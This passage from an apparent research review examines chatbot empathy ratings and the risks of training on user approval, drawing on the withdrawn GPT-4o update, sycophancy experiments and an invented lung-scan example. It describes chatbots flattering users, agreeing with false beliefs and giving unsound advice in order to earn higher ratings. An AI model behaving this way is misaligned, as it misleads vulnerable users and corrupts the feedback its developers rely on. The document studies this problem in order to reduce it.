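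Cao's interviews suggest why the label should matter more for some kinds of reply than for others. Participants described empathy as understanding, resonating (feeling what the other person feels), caring, expressing and helping. Most considered resonating and caring essential to human empathy but absent from AI. They still found a chatbot's understanding, supportive words and practical help meaningful. Almost all regarded AI empathy as a simulation, though one said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" it because that is more comforting.

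These 21 people can't represent chatbot users in general, and the study included only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot before, which left out those who find chatbots cold. But other sources suggest the same thing. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation*, a systematic review, includes a study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, rated its cognitive empathy higher than its affective empathy. Seitz, in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, argues that a healthcare chatbot may seem inauthentic when it claims to feel something. One of Cox's participants said of the emotional panel that the chatbot tried to express sympathy "but it felt fake".

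Users may give a chatbot a high empathy score because its replies express care well, even if they believe it feels nothing. A high score therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has fooled them into thinking it cares. The CARE item on compassion can't distinguish users who believe the chatbot cares from those who don't, so it would be better to ask how well the replies expressed care and, separately, whether users felt cared for.

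### Biases that may weaken and biases that may appear

Patients may rate a doctor generously because they are grateful for past kindness, don't want to harm the doctor's career, or worry that a low score will sour their next appointment. These motives should matter less when they rate a chatbot. If they inflate doctors' scores but not chatbots', a direct comparison is unfair to the chatbot.

But politeness may not disappear completely. Nyman and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to treat computers as social beings. The experts who helped develop PETS evidently agreed, since the original 100 statements included "I thanked the system" and "I apologized to the system". Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year may also feel loyal to it, which a study of single conversations would miss.

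Low expectations could raise chatbots' scores. A user who expects a generic reply may give a high rating to any reply that mentions her father. Her ratings would then fall as she got used to such replies, even if the chatbot stayed the same. Novelty would have the same effect. Researchers could check for both by asking users beforehand what they expect and comparing each user's ratings of her first and twentieth conversations.

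Raising expectations can make an answer disappointing. One participant in Cox's study was disappointed because the emotional panel had led them to expect a more empathetic and personal answer than the one that followed. The same answer might have seemed adequate without the panel.

The most serious new problem is probably that unhappy users leave. Few patients walk out in the middle of a consultation, and a receptionist can hand a form to everyone who comes out. A chatbot's user can close the window at any moment. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users would give a chatbot 45 out of 50 and the other 400 would give it 25, for a true average of 37. If half of the satisfied users fill in the form but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do, the average will be

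(300 × 45 + 40 × 25) / 340 ≈ 42.6

If the questionnaire appears only at the end of a conversation, it misses users who leave early, and collecting more ratings the same way wouldn't correct this bias. The bias could also reverse a comparison between chatbots, because one that drives its unhappiest users away early may score higher than one that keeps them talking until the questionnaire appears.

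Published studies probably understate the problem of users leaving before they rate the chatbot, because Ali's and Cox's participants were paid to take part. In ordinary use, developers could ask a random sample of users to rate the chatbot partway through the conversation, and report what share of all conversations received a rating. Trained observers have an advantage because they can code the transcripts of abandoned conversations, including the last reply before the user left.

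## What happens when user ratings become the training target

A developer can use user ratings to check a chatbot or as a target for training it. If users of a finished chatbot fill in the CARE measure and the developer reads the average, the ratings describe replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. If the developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, its replies change in whatever way raises the scores. When users give generous marks to pleasant but unhelpful replies, a check becomes somewhat less accurate, whereas training on those marks makes such replies more common.

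### How training on approval works

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text, and then to imitate examples of good replies. User approval can enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In outline:

1. The model receives a user's message and writes several replies.
2. Reward signals score each reply. One may score correctness, another safety, and another how well users like such replies, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
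3. The training software combines the scores, giving some signals more weight than others.
4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The cycle repeats with other messages.

Training a chatbot on user ratings can make it flattering even if nobody wants that. If users slightly prefer replies that agree with them, those replies receive slightly more reward, and over many repetitions the chatbot can learn to agree habitually.

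Training on user ratings can also make them less informative, even if users go on rating exactly as before. Suppose a rating is the sum of how much a reply helps and how much it flatters, and the two vary independently. Flattery then distorts the rating in the same way as a bias that varies between doctors distorts their patients' averages. Before training, some replies are useless and others excellent, so helpfulness might have a standard deviation of 4 and flattery one of 2. The correlation between rating and helpfulness is then 4 / √(4² + 2²), or 0.89. Training gets rid of the useless replies first. Once nearly all replies are about as helpful as the model can make them, the standard deviation of helpfulness might be only 1. If flattery still varies as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.45. After that, the model can raise its ratings mainly by flattering more. The real problem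 may be worse, because the example assumes that flattery doesn't make replies less helpful, and a chatbot can sometimes please a user only by leaving out what the user needs to hear.

### Paying for patients' scores

Medicine has some experience with rewarding patients' approval. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a programme run by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, in which hospitals can earn money for higher scores on HCAHPS, the national patient survey.

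A study by Fenton and colleagues (2012) is often cited against tying payments to patient satisfaction. According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, the study found that more satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department, but the most satisfied were more likely to be admitted to hospital, had higher total and prescription costs, and were more likely to die.

The link between higher patient satisfaction and higher mortality doesn't show that pleasing patients causes deaths. Serious illness could explain both, since seriously ill people see their doctors often, have higher medical spending and die sooner, and they may also grow fond of their doctors. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a survey of 10,157 American adults, partly supports this explanation. Satisfaction was higher among people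 with higher medical spending, but it was also higher among people in better physical and mental health, who should live longer. Illness can therefore explain the higher mortality only if it raises satisfaction in some way that people's answers about their own health don't capture.

*Elements of patient satisfaction*, by contrast, cites research in which satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. The *Primer* cites a comparison in which major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. None of these studies tested what happens when hospitals start to earn money for their scores. They show that satisfaction and good care don't always go together, but they don't show that payment is the cause.

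Antibiotics show more clearly how payment could do harm, because a doctor can often please a patient with a prescription that does little for a cold or cough. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review that draws on English research, reports that patients were less satisfied at practices that prescribed few antibiotics, though those practices may have differed in other ways. Studies that changed how doctors prescribe are more informative, but their results are mixed. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers delayed prescriptions, which patients use only if they don't improve. Two British studies found lower satisfaction with them, though the difference was significant in only one. A New Zealand study found slightly higher satisfaction, and a Spanish one found no significant difference.

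The effect may depend on what the patient wanted. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of acute cough in several countries, 95% of patients were satisfied with the consultation. Those who had hoped for antibiotics and didn't get them had 0.39 times the odds of being satisfied (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.90). A prescription made no clear difference to the other patients' satisfaction. If a doctor's pay depends on satisfaction rankings, the disappointed patients could still affect it a great deal, because a few low ratings can change the rankings when nearly everyone is satisfied.

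*Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough* followed Chinese patients until they recovered. Those who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of being more satisfied. They reported recovering in 6.1 days, compared with 8.3 for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.125). The study was too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but it illustrates how satisfaction ratings can be higher without clear evidence that patients benefited.

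Doctors also get little feedback on how to please patients. In the multi-country study, their guesses about which patients were satisfied were barely better than chance (kappa 0.04). When a chatbot is trained, every reply gets a score, and the software adjusts the model accordingly. A chatbot also has no professional duty that might make it refuse the prescription anyway, unless its developer trains it to act as if it had one.

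### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment of its own update is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can tell from this case how much the clicks contributed.

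According to OpenAI, some expert testers said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. User approval was therefore part of both the training target and the test of the result. If users like being flattered, asking them whether they like the new version can't reveal that it flatters them more.

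In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but only when users later find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), its documentation for GPT-5 describes training against sycophancy as well, using a reward signal.

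### Why users reward agreement

The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an example from a study of sycophancy in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

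*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

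Nobody established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some of the people may have been right to feel vindicated. Two further experiments avoided that problem by asking their 1,605 participants to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Endorsement reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. Because the experiments had no neutral chatbot, part of the gap in ratings may come from participants' dislike of disapproval. Participants also rated quality, not empathy, though a user who feels a chatbot has taken her side would probably rate it highly for understanding too.

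One of these experiments also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. The harm came from the chatbot agreeing with people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to be both kind and honest.

Newer models still favour the user's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, and there was no trend over time.

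User approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish every stage. After learning from example replies, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general, but it doesn't rule out an effect from ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, which are a different kind of data. The example replies may also come from existing models, which earlier training on approval could have shaped.

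### Whether warmth itself makes a chatbot less accurate

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. The models learned by imitating these replies, not from users' ratings, but the experiment is still relevant to ratings because it tests what else changes when a developer makes a chatbot warmer.

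The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They conclude that warmth caused the errors.

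Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three models on a warm version and, separately, an unchanged version of 15,870 conversations from the same source. Training on the unchanged conversations also made the models worse. On the four kinds of test that Ibrahim's team used, the models trained on warm conversations scored lower than those trained on unchanged ones in four of 12 comparisons, higher in seven and the same in one.

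The two results are hard to reconcile. Shi's models were all small, and small models may lose more accuracy from any extra training, which would hide an effect of warmth. In Ibrahim's experiment, the cold replies were more direct as well as less warm, and the directness could have protected accuracy. Together, the two studies support the view that training for warmth can come with a loss of accuracy, and that a developer who measures only warmth won't notice the loss.

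### A reply that scores better and advises worse

In an invented example, a woman with a spot on her lung writes to a chatbot three days before her second scan. She says she feels fine, can't face the waiting room after what happened to her father, and is thinking of cancelling.

- Reply A tells her it makes sense that the waiting room brings back her father's illness. It explains that feeling well can't show whether the spot has grown, advises her to go, and suggests asking a friend to sit with her.
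- Reply B tells her that she knows her own body, that feeling fine is a good sign, and that waiting until she is ready would be a way of looking after herself.
- Reply C tells her to go, because early lung cancer often has no symptoms and a delay could make it harder to treat.

She might fill in the CARE form like this:

| CARE items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At ease, telling her story, listening, whole person (out of 20) | 16 | 18 | 9 |
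| Understanding her concerns, care and compassion (out of 10) | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Being positive (out of 5) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Explaining clearly (out of 5) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Taking control, making a plan (out of 10) | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Total (out of 50) | 38 | 46 | 22 |
| Is the advice sound? | Yes | No | Yes |

Training on these totals would make replies like B more common. The patient rated B sincerely, because it did make her feel better. One item on the form is whether the chatbot was positive without being dishonest, but she cannot know that feeling fine is weak evidence about the spot. She might answer very differently after a later scan, but by then the model would already have been trained on her score.

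### Whether trained coding is a safer target

A coder using Bylund and Makoul's system would probably grade A and B both at level 4, because both treat her difficulty as legitimate. This would remove B's eight-point lead but wouldn't put A ahead, because coders grade the response to a feeling, not the medical advice that comes with it.

Stock phrases can also raise coded scores more easily than user ratings. Reply C could rise to level 4 just by adding a sympathetic opening sentence. Adding "What worries you most?" to every message would earn credit under VR-CoDES for making room for the user to say more, even if the chatbot ignored the answer. User ratings offer some protection against this, because users may tire of the repetition.

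People can't code the huge number of replies that training requires, so in practice the target would be an automated coder's scores, including their errors. Those errors can be large. Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of replies for empathy, then checked how often automated scores ranked the same reply higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores did so in 80% of pairs. A warmth score based on patterns of wording did so in only 31%, so training on it would often have favoured the reply that people found less empathic. Ibrahim's team had used this score to track warmth, although human raters also confirmed that the team's models had become warmer.

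Shi and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that combined an automated empathy score with terms for length and quality. The model's empathy score rose, but it recalled fewer facts, became less honest about what it believed and gave in to users slightly more often. This was one training run with one small model, so it is only preliminary evidence that replacing users with an automated judge doesn't remove the problem.

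### Pairing empathy with accuracy and disagreement

A developer could add a second score for sound advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CARE totals are 0.70 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.30 for C. If sound advice earns a bonus of 0.1, B still ranks first despite its unsound advice, with 0.90 to A's 0.80. With a bonus of 0.5, A ranks first with 1.20, but B still beats C by 0.90 to 0.80. The weights therefore matter as much as the choice of scores, which fits OpenAI's explanation that new signals had diluted an older one. For medical advice, it would be safer to give unsound replies no reward and use empathy only to rank the sound ones, which would put A first and B last.

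Scoring accuracy alone would leave A and C tied, and there is evidence that pushing chatbots to be accurate makes them colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. An automated judge scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge what the user had shared. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of conversations and failed to acknowledge what the user had shared in 5.5%. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy to 7.4% but raised acknowledgement failures to 41.8%. With a prompt that asked for both accuracy and acknowledgement, the rates were 24.9% for sycophancy and about 1% for acknowledgement failures.

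Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that last prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. The prompt changed the model's instructions, not its training, but it shows that much of the conflict between warmth and honesty is avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest seeking the same balance in training, by rewarding warmth and accuracy together or by using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

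A test of whether a chatbot will disagree with a user has to be long enough to be difficult. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), short tests found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 results for recent models, each based on about 30 replies. In the longer conversations of *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply. A chatbot could pass a short test by telling the woman to keep her appointment when she first mentions cancelling, then give in when she asks a third time.

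Pulipaka and colleagues also ask developers not to train on their judge, because a model would learn to match the way the judge interprets the rules. The same caution applies to any check in such a pair. If the developer rewards sound advice during training, people who had no part in setting that reward should check the advice in a separate sample of conversations, and the developer should not use their findings in the next round of training.
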